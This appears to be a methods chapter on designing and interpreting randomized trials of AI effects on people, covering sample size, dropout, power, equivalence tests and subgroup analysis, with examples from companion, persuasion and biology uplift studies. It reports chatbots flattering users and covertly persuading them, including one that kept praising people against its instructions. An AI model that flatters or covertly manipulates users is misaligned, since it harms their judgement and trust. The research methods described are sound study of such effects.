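A control group that does another daily activity can help researchers separate the effects of AI from those of a daily routine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. If everyone had used the companion, the researchers might have mistaken an ordinary habit for a sign that AI is unusually addictive.

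Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, returned to the 28-day trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (The survey asked about AI and humans separately, so people could choose both.)

These before-and-after changes have no control group, but the researchers had randomized the conversation topics:

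| Assigned topic | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The pattern suggests that talking about personal matters with AI makes people more willing to do so again. It doesn't show that they talked less to friends, because the survey measured preferences, not behavior.

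*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not report spending less time with others. This comparison measures the effect of sycophancy, not the effect of using AI for personal advice in general. The trial also had a group with no AI, which could help measure that broader effect.

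### Personalization or repeated use

Weeks of use also give a chatbot time to learn about its user. *Tailored to you* tested how this matters with 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalization made no detectable difference to these changes. The researchers attribute them to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the daily topics also changed and every group used an AI. Unlike the comparison between versions, the comparison between Monday and Friday is not randomized.

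After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalization said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group did not show the same drop, and its comfort with asking experts was 0.29 SD higher than in the group without personalization. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and less like a replacement for a person.

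As noted earlier, people with personalized chatbots took up less advice in the first session. In the memory group, the chatbot's memories can't have caused this, because it had none yet. But its prompt already contained instructions on how to personalize, which may have changed its replies. A trial of personalization could therefore include a group whose chatbot has those instructions but never receives personal information.

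### Why comparing heavy and light users breaks the randomization

In the 28-day trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. But the researchers randomized the type of chatbot and the topic, not how long people talked. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this problem, because the breakup came later.

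Adjusting for use can also distort the comparison between randomized groups. Fang and colleagues reported that people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people with text who used it for the same amount of time. But the type of chatbot itself affected how long people talked:

| Chatbot | Average daily use |
| --- | --- |
| Text | 4.4 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.6 minutes |
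| Engaging voice | 6.2 minutes |

Six minutes a day is typical for users of the engaging voice but above average for text users. If people who are becoming lonelier talk for longer, text users at six minutes will tend to be lonelier than voice users at six minutes, even if voice has no effect on loneliness. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for use, avoids this error and includes any effect that voice has by making people talk longer.

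Researchers could test whether heavy use causes loneliness by randomly assigning different daily limits or by sending reminders to a random half of participants. Suppose the reminders add 4 minutes of use a day and raise loneliness by 0.02 points. The estimated effect is then 0.02 / 4 = 0.005 points per extra daily minute, for people who respond to reminders. As in the covert persuasion experiment, this calculation assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only by changing use.

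### Dropout

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they can become different if some people drop out of the study, even if the same number leave each group.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 people use different chatbots, neither of which affects loneliness. Half of each group scores 3 on a loneliness scale, and the other half scores 2. The first chatbot annoys lonely people, and 20 of them quit. The second bores sociable people, and 20 of them quit. The average score of those who remain is 2.38 in the first group and 2.63 in the second, so the second chatbot appears to make people lonelier.

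The risk varies greatly between trials:

| Trial | Number at start | Finished or analyzed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert persuasion | 3,160 randomized | 81% |
| Personalization | 1,107 began the first session | 90% |
| Relationship-seeking AI | 2,028 randomized | 89% |
| 28 days of ChatGPT | 2,539 enrolled | 39% |

In the covert persuasion trial, response rates were almost identical in the three groups. Velez and colleagues also checked whether respondents differed across groups in traits such as age, politics and earlier opinions, and found no sign that they did. In the personalization trial, the researchers analyzed only people who finished all five sessions. Dropout rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but that alone can't show that the same kinds of people left each group.

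The 28-day trial lost far more people, often through rules that depended on how they used the chatbot. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. If one version bores people, these rules remove the bored people from that group and keep those who liked it. The researchers also excluded 29 people who typed to a voice chatbot. Nobody in the text group could be excluded for speaking instead of typing, because their chatbot had no voice function.

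The researchers had preregistered these exclusions, so they couldn't choose rules to favor a particular result. But preregistration doesn't keep the groups comparable. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the people later analyzed in the personal-topic group chose AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The exclusions may have caused it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

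The covert persuasion trial avoided much of this problem by removing inactive people before randomization. After randomization, researchers should keep surveying everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. If some still don't answer, the researchers can recalculate the result under different assumptions about them, for example that all the nonrespondents in one group had become lonelier and none in the other had. If the conclusion holds even under such unfavorable assumptions, it doesn't depend on who dropped out.

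## Choosing the sample size when effects are small

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert arguments. Detecting the smaller effect takes about a hundred times as many people, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Researchers therefore have to decide, before recruiting anyone, what size of effect they want to detect.

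### The formula

For a trial that compares the averages of two equally large groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 − R²) / d²

- **d** is the smallest effect the trial should reliably detect, in SDs.
- **z₁** is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must lie to count as significant. It is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% test, which looks for effects in either direction.
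- **z₂** sets the power. It is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, and 1.28 for a 90% chance.
- **R²** is the share of the variation in final answers that researchers can predict from information collected before the treatment. With no such information, it is 0.

With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the formula becomes 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d². It gives these numbers per group:

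| Effect to detect | R² = 0 | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 SD (the overt conversation) | 121 | 61 | 24 |
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 196 | 78 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 785 | 314 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,140 | 1,260 |
| 0.034 SD (the covert arguments) | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,700 |

The sample size of 1,570 per group counts only people who finish the study. If researchers expect 81% to answer the last survey, as in the field experiment, they need to start with 1,940 per group.

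*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an earlier version of the paper on perceived bias discussed above, shows how researchers chose the sample size for a real trial. They wanted 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15 SD and assumed an R² of 0.5. The formula gives 467 people per group, and their own simulations suggested 500. With four groups, they needed 2,000 people, and they aimed for 2,500 because they expected to exclude some.

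They chose 0.15 SD because it was about a quarter of the persuasive effect in their pilot study, but they admit, "We have no scientific justification for this number." The same is true of many trials. It is better to start from the decision the trial is meant to inform, for example by asking how large a shift in opinion would make a company withdraw a model.

Uplift studies are usually too small to detect modest effects. Only three of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. Without a baseline measure, a study of the median size, 110 people, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 SD or larger.

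Researchers also have to stick to the sample size they choose. If they keep checking the results and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they will often find effects that don't exist. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a treatment with no effect and checked each one 100 times. About 38% reached significance in at least one check. Researchers who want to stop early can use methods designed for repeated checks, which apply a stricter threshold at each check.

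### What a baseline measure buys

If people's first and final answers correlate at r, the first answers explain a fraction r² of the variance in the final answers. With a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for first answers therefore cuts the required sample by about half.

Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's opinion on basic income, along with information such as how much they trusted the platform. Their main comparison used 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 from the other two. Without the earlier information, the standard error would have been about √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or 0.040 SD. The reported standard error was 0.018. The variance fell to (0.018/0.040)², or about a fifth, which implies an R² near 0.8. (This is a rough figure, since averaging three questions also narrows the spread of answers a little.)

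With the earlier measures, 2,566 people thus gave an estimate as precise as more than 12,000 would have given without them. Baseline measures help much less when the outcome is something participants have never done, such as a difficult laboratory task, because researchers can ask little beforehand that predicts who will succeed.

### Reading an estimate of 0.034

Multiplying a trial's standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest effect it can detect with 80% power. For the covert arguments, this is 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the estimate of 0.034. If the true effect were exactly 0.034, a two-sided test would detect it in slightly under half of trials like this one.

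Velez and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether opinions moved toward the side the chatbot argued for. To be significant, an estimate then has to be only 1.64 standard errors above zero, which raises the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 to about 60%. However, a one-sided test can't show that the arguments backfired. The researchers registered the direction before they collected any outcome data, so they couldn't choose it to suit the results.

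A two-sided test would have doubled the p-value from 0.025 to 0.05, the usual cut-off. The seven weekly surveys during the treatment, which each used only one question, gave estimates from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none of them significant. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the covert arguments worked, but much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because the top of the 95% interval, 0.069 SD, is only a fifth of the overt effect.

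### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose a chatbot raises support for free buses by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, so the true effect is 0.1 SD. A trial with 50 people per group has a standard error of 5 points. The estimate must be at least 1.96 × 5, or 9.8 points, to be statistically significant, which is almost four times the true effect.

About 8% of such trials would reach significance. The significant estimates would average 12 points in size, nearly five times the true effect, and about one in eleven would have the wrong sign. If journals and newspapers reported only these trials, readers would think the chatbot was very persuasive, even though every research team had analyzed its data correctly.

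Significant results exaggerate the true effect less as power rises. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power, where significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them have the wrong sign. The factor is about 1.4 at 50% power and about 1.1 at 80%. Low power is common even in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median clinical trial in its data had 13% power, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.9.

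When the true effect is small, a small trial can reach significance only by overestimating it. Researchers sometimes reason instead that because significance is hard to reach in a small trial, an effect that reaches it must be strong. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes this reasoning as a fallacy.

An exaggerated result can also make the next trial too small. A team that believed the 12-point estimate would plan for an effect of 0.48 SD and recruit 68 people per group, when it needed 1,570. The new trial would have about a 9% chance of detecting the true effect. If the team found no effect, people might blame the newer model or the different participants rather than the exaggerated first estimate.

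### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows that a non-significant result can establish little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet (6.6%).

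People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial had seemed large enough when the researchers planned it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number per group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

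Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. Hong and colleagues assumed 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. But the tasks were much harder than expected. With a two-sided test and 80% power, they would have needed about 320 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%.

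Some other results favored AI. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, their conclusion that the AI models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is too strong, because the main result does not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

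Tracking how many steps each participant completes requires fewer people than a pass-or-fail outcome, which treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), researchers should state what an uplift study does and doesn't have enough power to show.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough

A safety decision often depends on whether an effect is small enough to accept. Researchers can test this with an equivalence test, but not with an ordinary significance test. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect that would concern them, Δ. They then test whether the true effect is below Δ and whether it is above −Δ. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

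The 90% interval for the covert arguments runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. The effect would have counted as too small to matter if Velez and colleagues had set Δ at 0.1 SD, but not if they had set it at 0.05 SD. The conclusion also depends on the outcome used. On the yes-or-no version of the basic income question, the 90% interval reaches 3.2 percentage points, so the trial couldn't have ruled out a shift of 2 points in a vote.

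*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) set its limit in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether safeguards in AI hiring, such as a right to appeal, matter more to job seekers when the AI makes more errors. They registered a limit of ±0.05 for the change in each safeguard's effect as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%:

| Safeguard | Change (90% interval) | Within ±0.05? |
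| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to appeal | 0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) | Yes |
| Right to opt out | 0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) | Yes |
| Explanation | 0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) | No |

With a limit of ±0.03, explanations and bias audits would have narrowly failed. Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the data can always find one that their result passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI graders, handles limits calculated afterwards more carefully, reporting them as the effect sizes the data rule out rather than as proof that an effect is negligible.

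If only an increase in harm would be worrying, researchers need just the upper half of the test. With 80% power, the number per group is:

n = 12.4 × (1 − R²) / (Δ − expected effect)²

Without baseline measures, ruling out an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,240 people per group if the true effect is zero, and nearly 5,000 if it is 0.05 SD, because the trial then has to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1. Showing that an AI is safe enough can therefore take more participants than showing that it is harmful.

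### Multiplying a small effect by millions of users

Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the 1 percentage point they estimated could matter in a close election. If a company shifted the votes of its 10 million users by that much in a referendum, 100,000 votes would change.

The multiplication is reasonable when the same effect reaches everyone and each person's change adds to the total harm. But it also multiplies uncertainty and bias. The 95% interval, from −1.6 to 3.7 points, becomes a range from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained. If 0.5 points of the shift came from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, half of the 100,000 votes would not be real.

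The total can also be misleading for reasons that a larger trial wouldn't fix. An effect measured the day after a conversation may have faded by election day. Rival chatbots may push voters in opposite directions. Ordinary users, who aren't paid to take part, may encounter the arguments less often than trial participants do. Even 100,000 extra votes wouldn't change the result of a contest decided by a million.

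For rare and serious harms, the opposite mistake is more likely. If a trial gives a chatbot to 1,500 people and none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500, at the 95% level. (If the rate is about 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is 5%.) At that rate, 200,000 of 100 million users would be seriously harmed. No affordable trial can rule out a harm that affects one user in 100,000, so researchers have to look for it in chat logs and incident reports.

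### Many outcomes and stricter thresholds

If an AI affects none of 12 unrelated outcomes, a trial that tests each one at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹²). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming a single primary outcome in advance and planning the sample size around it. Researchers can report the others as secondary results.

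If several outcomes matter equally, researchers can correct for the number of tests. With 12 p-values, the Holm method compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Velez and colleagues used it on nine questions about their platform. One finding was that the covert group thought the platform was trying to persuade them. The correction raised its p-value from about 0.005 to 0.049.

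*Principles and Guidelines* also proposes a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyze their data. Patra and Jha explain that some statisticians consider the usual threshold too weak because, by one calculation, a p-value of 0.05 favors a real effect over no effect by at most about 2.5 to 1, compared with up to 14 to 1 for 0.005.

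The stricter threshold raises z₁ from 1.96 to 2.81, so a trial needs about 1.7 times as many people. A trial of the overt conversation would need 205 people per group instead of 121, and a trial of the covert arguments about 23,000 instead of 13,600. If researchers adopt the threshold without recruiting more people, a trial planned for 80% power has only 50%. Its significant results would exaggerate the effect by about 29% on average instead of 12%. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that both stricter thresholds and corrections for multiple tests can increase this exaggeration.

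Patra and Jha report that other statisticians want researchers to justify the threshold by the consequences of each kind of error. That suits safety trials better than a fixed rule. A false alarm may delay a useful product, but a missed danger may hurt people, and a threshold of 0.005 makes missed dangers more common. *Principles and Guidelines* allows a looser threshold for replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but small uplift studies of dangerous abilities wouldn't qualify.

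Its other advice on sample size is also risky. It describes 0.3 to 0.4 SD as a conservative effect size to plan for when no earlier estimates exist. At the 0.005 threshold, a target of 0.3 SD requires about 300 people per group, and a study of that size would have only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD.

### Studies that aim to describe

Some researchers think uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT completed all three days of work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, even a result of four against one would not have been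 statistically significant.

They argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the AI. In their preparatory work, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem, which a success rate alone would not have revealed, suggests that advice on operating equipment is one place where developers could limit misuse.

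Observing people is a good way to find out how AI helps or hinders them, but the differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. In a group of five, one unusually careful person can change the success rate by 20 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better. Their rule of thumb for the size of the AI group is to divide 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt, so a 1% chance means 100 people. They connect this to detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but the chance of giving up is not the same as the chance of success. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes.

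They also say that regulators and designers don't currently use such studies for yes-or-no decisions, but Paskov and colleagues report that decision-makers increasingly rely on uplift studies to decide whether to release a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 SD or more. It can reveal an alarming plan, but the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

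Researchers can describe how participants worked and measure the effect of AI in the same study. Hong and colleagues tracked each step, collected chat logs, and still compared the groups as randomized. The logs helped explain where AI fell short, since the models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A team that can recruit only ten participants can collect the same kinds of evidence, as long as it reports the confidence interval and doesn't conclude that the AI gave no uplift.

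## Finding out who is affected and what in the conversation did it

A trial's main result is an average effect, which can hide severe harm to a few people. The average also doesn't show what in the conversation caused the effect. Researchers usually need far more participants or a different design to study either question.

### Two populations with the same average

In this invented example, people's loneliness scores average 30 on a 100-point scale, with an SD of 10. A companion chatbot raises the average by 0.5 points, which could happen in two ways:

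| | Small effect on everyone | Large effect on a few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users affected | 100% | 2% |
| Rise in loneliness for each of them | 0.5 points | 25 points |
| Average rise | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Share scoring above 60 (0.13% without the chatbot) | 0.16% | 0.75% |

A rise of 0.05 SD is probably harmless in the first population but may not be in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the full spread of scores in the control and chatbot groups. With 5,000 people per group, about 7 in the control group would score above 60. In the chatbot group, about 8 would in the first population and about 37 in the second.

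The trial can't show which of those 37 people the chatbot harmed, because nobody knows how each would have scored without it. Even the number harmed can be uncertain. Suppose 10% of the control group and 12% of the chatbot group end up severely lonely. The trial would give this result if the chatbot harmed 2% of people and helped nobody, but also if it harmed 12% and helped a different 10%, who would have been severely lonely without it.

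If a trait measured beforehand, such as living alone, identifies the people at risk, researchers can learn more by comparing the chatbot's effect in people with and without that trait.

### Why subgroup differences need so many people

A difference between the effects in two subgroups is an interaction. Suppose a trial has N people, half of them with AI, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The researchers then split the sample into two equal subgroups:

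- Each subgroup has N/2 people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times larger.
- Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The interaction's standard error is therefore 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.
- If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

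*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the rule for an interaction half the size of the average effect. A trial that needs 3,140 people to detect an average effect of 0.1 SD would need about 50,000 to detect an interaction of 0.05 SD. With 3,140, it would have about an 11% chance of detecting the interaction.

The rule depends on the interaction being half the size of the average effect. If the AI affects only one of the two subgroups, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting the average effect.

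Follow-up trials can still need many more people than the trials they build on. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a two-group study has 100 people, and a follow-up testing whether something else reduces the effect by 70% needs 800 for the same power. The same arithmetic would apply to a trial testing whether a warning removes 70% of a chatbot's persuasive effect.

As with before-and-after tests, some researchers infer that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 0.20 SD in women (p = 0.01) and 0.10 SD in men (p = 0.21), each with a standard error of 0.08. The difference between the effects is 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.11 (p = 0.38), so these results don't show that the chatbot persuades only women. Data Colada suggests that this mistake is one reason so many interaction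 studies appear to succeed.

### Three ways to look for the people affected

The simplest approach is to preregister a few subgroups defined by traits measured before the treatment, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment. The covert arguments appeared to work better on the platform's heaviest users and on people who had reported moderate use of AI before the study, but most differences between subgroups were not statistically significant.

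Finding no difference between subgroups does not show that the effect is the same for everyone, though it is often taken as proof. Here, the average effect had a standard error of 0.018 SD, so the difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample would have had a standard error of about 0.036 SD. That comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.1 SD, three times the average effect.

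*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing subgroups in advance, such as people with low or high AI literacy, and calculating the statistical power to detect interactions. This is good advice, but few uplift studies could recruit enough people to follow it. With the paper's suggested planning effect of 0.3 SD and p-value threshold of 0.005, a study would need about 9,500 people to detect an interaction half as large as that effect (0.15 SD).

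Another approach is shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the overall average. The share of the original gap that remains is:

τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups, and s is the standard error of the subgroup's estimate. Suppose the overall effect is 0.10 SD, and one small subgroup has an estimate of 0.40 SD with s = 0.10. If τ is 0.05, shrinkage keeps a fifth of the gap between the two, so the new estimate is 0.16 SD. This guards against extreme results that arise by chance. But shrinkage usually assumes that the true effects cluster around the average, so it can make a group that really is in danger look close to average.

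Researchers can use machine-learning methods, such as causal forests, to search many combinations of traits for groups that respond unusually strongly. Estimating a group's effect from the same data that singled it out tends to exaggerate the effect. If an AI affects nobody and researchers divide 2,000 people into 20 equal groups, the largest of the 20 estimated effects will still average about 0.37 SD. Researchers should therefore search for groups in one part of the sample and measure the effects in another. Even then, they can't use the method to find people whose vulnerability depends on something nobody measured.

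### Topics, prompts and models are samples too

A trial of free buses shows how well an AI argues for free buses. To say something about political persuasion in general, researchers need to test many topics, because the effect differs from one to another. If they choose k topics at random and divide N people equally among them, the standard error of the average effect across topics is:

√(τ²/k + 4σ²/N)

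Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across topics. With τ = 3 points and σ = 25 points, the standard errors are:

| Number of topics | 3,000 people | 30,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 30 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |

With one topic, recruiting ten times as many people makes almost no difference. The same applies to prompts and models. Researchers rarely choose topics at random, so the formula may understate how much an untested topic could differ.

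The analysis must also let the AI's effect vary. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used random intercepts for issues, which let the usual level of signing differ between petitions, but not the AI's effect. Letting the effect differ would require random slopes. The researchers also repeated the analysis leaving out one issue at a time, which can reveal whether one petition is responsible for a result.

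*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also adjusted for ten issues but estimated a single effect across all of them. It did treat the persuaders as a sample, which matters because one expert who talks to twenty people provides less evidence about experts in general than twenty experts who each talk to one.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants each chose one of five books, and the analysis allowed the results of five experimental conditions to differ across five language models. If participants were evenly spread, each of the 25 combinations had about 80 people. That is enough to avoid assuming that all the models behave alike, but too few to rank them, because the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or more between two models' effects.

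*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined separate studies using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies, for example because they used different language models or conversation designs.

### Different countries, different outcomes

In the Gemini 3 Pro trial, Akbulut and colleagues compared Britain, the United States and India on 12 outcomes. India differed significantly from the other countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign petitions, talk to an adviser or give up money.

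These comparisons combined all three conditions, including the people who only read flip cards. They therefore show that outcomes differed between countries, not that the AI's effect did. In this invented example, as in the trial, a third of each country's participants read the cards:

| | Signed after cards | Signed after AI | AI's effect | Signed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 50% | 55% | +5 points | 53% |
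| Country B | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 37% |

More people sign the petition in Country A, but the AI has twice the effect in Country B. People in Country A may be more willing to sign petitions even without the AI.

To compare the AI's effects between countries, researchers would subtract the cards' result from the AI's in each country and then test whether those gaps differ. The trial was too small to do this well. For petition signing, it could reliably detect a difference between India and Britain only if their effects were about 12 percentage points apart, twice the AI's overall advantage over the cards of roughly 6 points.

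Which group is affected more can also depend on how the effect is measured. If AI raises signing from 5% to 10% in one country and from 50% to 58% in another, the effect is larger in the second country in percentage points (8 against 5) but larger in the first as an odds ratio (2.1 against 1.4).

Even a clear difference between countries in the AI's effects would be hard to attribute to nationality. Each country had its own three policies, and India had different investment funds. The participants were online crowd workers, who may differ from the public in ways that vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply to another. That is a sensible reason to test in several countries, but their comparisons don't show that Gemini was more manipulative or more persuasive in one country than in another.

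### Why features of a conversation are not random

Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a trial in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* in which people are randomly assigned to a civil or a rude chatbot, then report how they feel about democratic institutions. A therapist and an internet troll both get the rude one. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange gets worse.

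We can validly estimate the effect of assignment by comparing everyone assigned to one chatbot with everyone assigned to the other. Comparing rude conversations with polite ones doesn't give the effect of rudeness, because different kinds of people tend to have them, and those people may have had different opinions of democracy from the start.

Features of a conversation also vary together. A ruder conversation may be longer or more emotional, so even a random difference in rudeness may change something else. And the same words can mean different things depending on what came before them. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells someone it understands their concern about democratic institutions. The person may find this sincere after a respectful exchange but patronizing after a series of dismissive replies.

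### Praise, pressure and career doubt

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), an audit of a real trial, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In the trial, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. Nepal, Soh and colleagues examined all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies to find out why.

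In the larger study, the chatbot was instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns. The share ranged from 24% to 73% across participants. People who received more praise reported more career doubt afterwards, but this doesn't show that the praise was harmful. People who were already doubtful had drawn more praise, and the link disappeared when the researchers took doubt at the start into account.

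Requests to make a decision were the only feature still linked to a later outcome after correction for the 32 combinations tested. Among 107 people, a 1 SD increase in the number of requests was associated with 0.25 SD more doubt (interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjustment for initial doubt, age and gender. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the pressure to decide made people doubtful and recommend limiting it.

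The explanation is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, because the chatbot almost always asked again when someone didn't choose, so indecisive people received more requests. Adjusting for a questionnaire answered before the program can't account for doubts people developed during it. The link was also weaker and not significant in the smaller study, and the number of requests didn't predict any outcome a month later.

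The finding about praise has the same problem. Nepal and colleagues say their results show that the chatbot did not flatter people in a harmful way, but the study didn't randomize praise either. Unmeasured differences between people can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. Everyone also received some praise, so the data can't show what would have happened without any.

### How to test a feature

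To find out whether repeated requests cause doubt, researchers should randomize them. They could assign people to two versions of the chatbot that behave identically until someone declines to choose. One version then asks again, and the other moves on.

The researchers can compare everyone in the two groups, or only those who declined at least once. The second comparison leaves out people who never encountered the difference between the versions, and it is still fair because the versions were identical until a person first declined. Fresh and Shin describe a related design in which the software randomizes the next message at a chosen point in the conversation. This design estimates the effect only at that point.

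Changing the system prompt may not change what the chatbot does. In the career trial, researchers prompted the chatbot to ask gently challenging questions in one study but not in the other, yet it challenged people in about 1% of its turns in both. Researchers therefore need to check the transcripts or use software to insert or block messages directly.

Researchers also need to separate the effects of features that occur together. In the larger study, 45% of the chatbot's requests for a decision came with praise in the same turn. A factorial design could randomize the repeated requests and the praise separately. Prewritten messages would keep the wording the same across groups but would make the conversation less natural.

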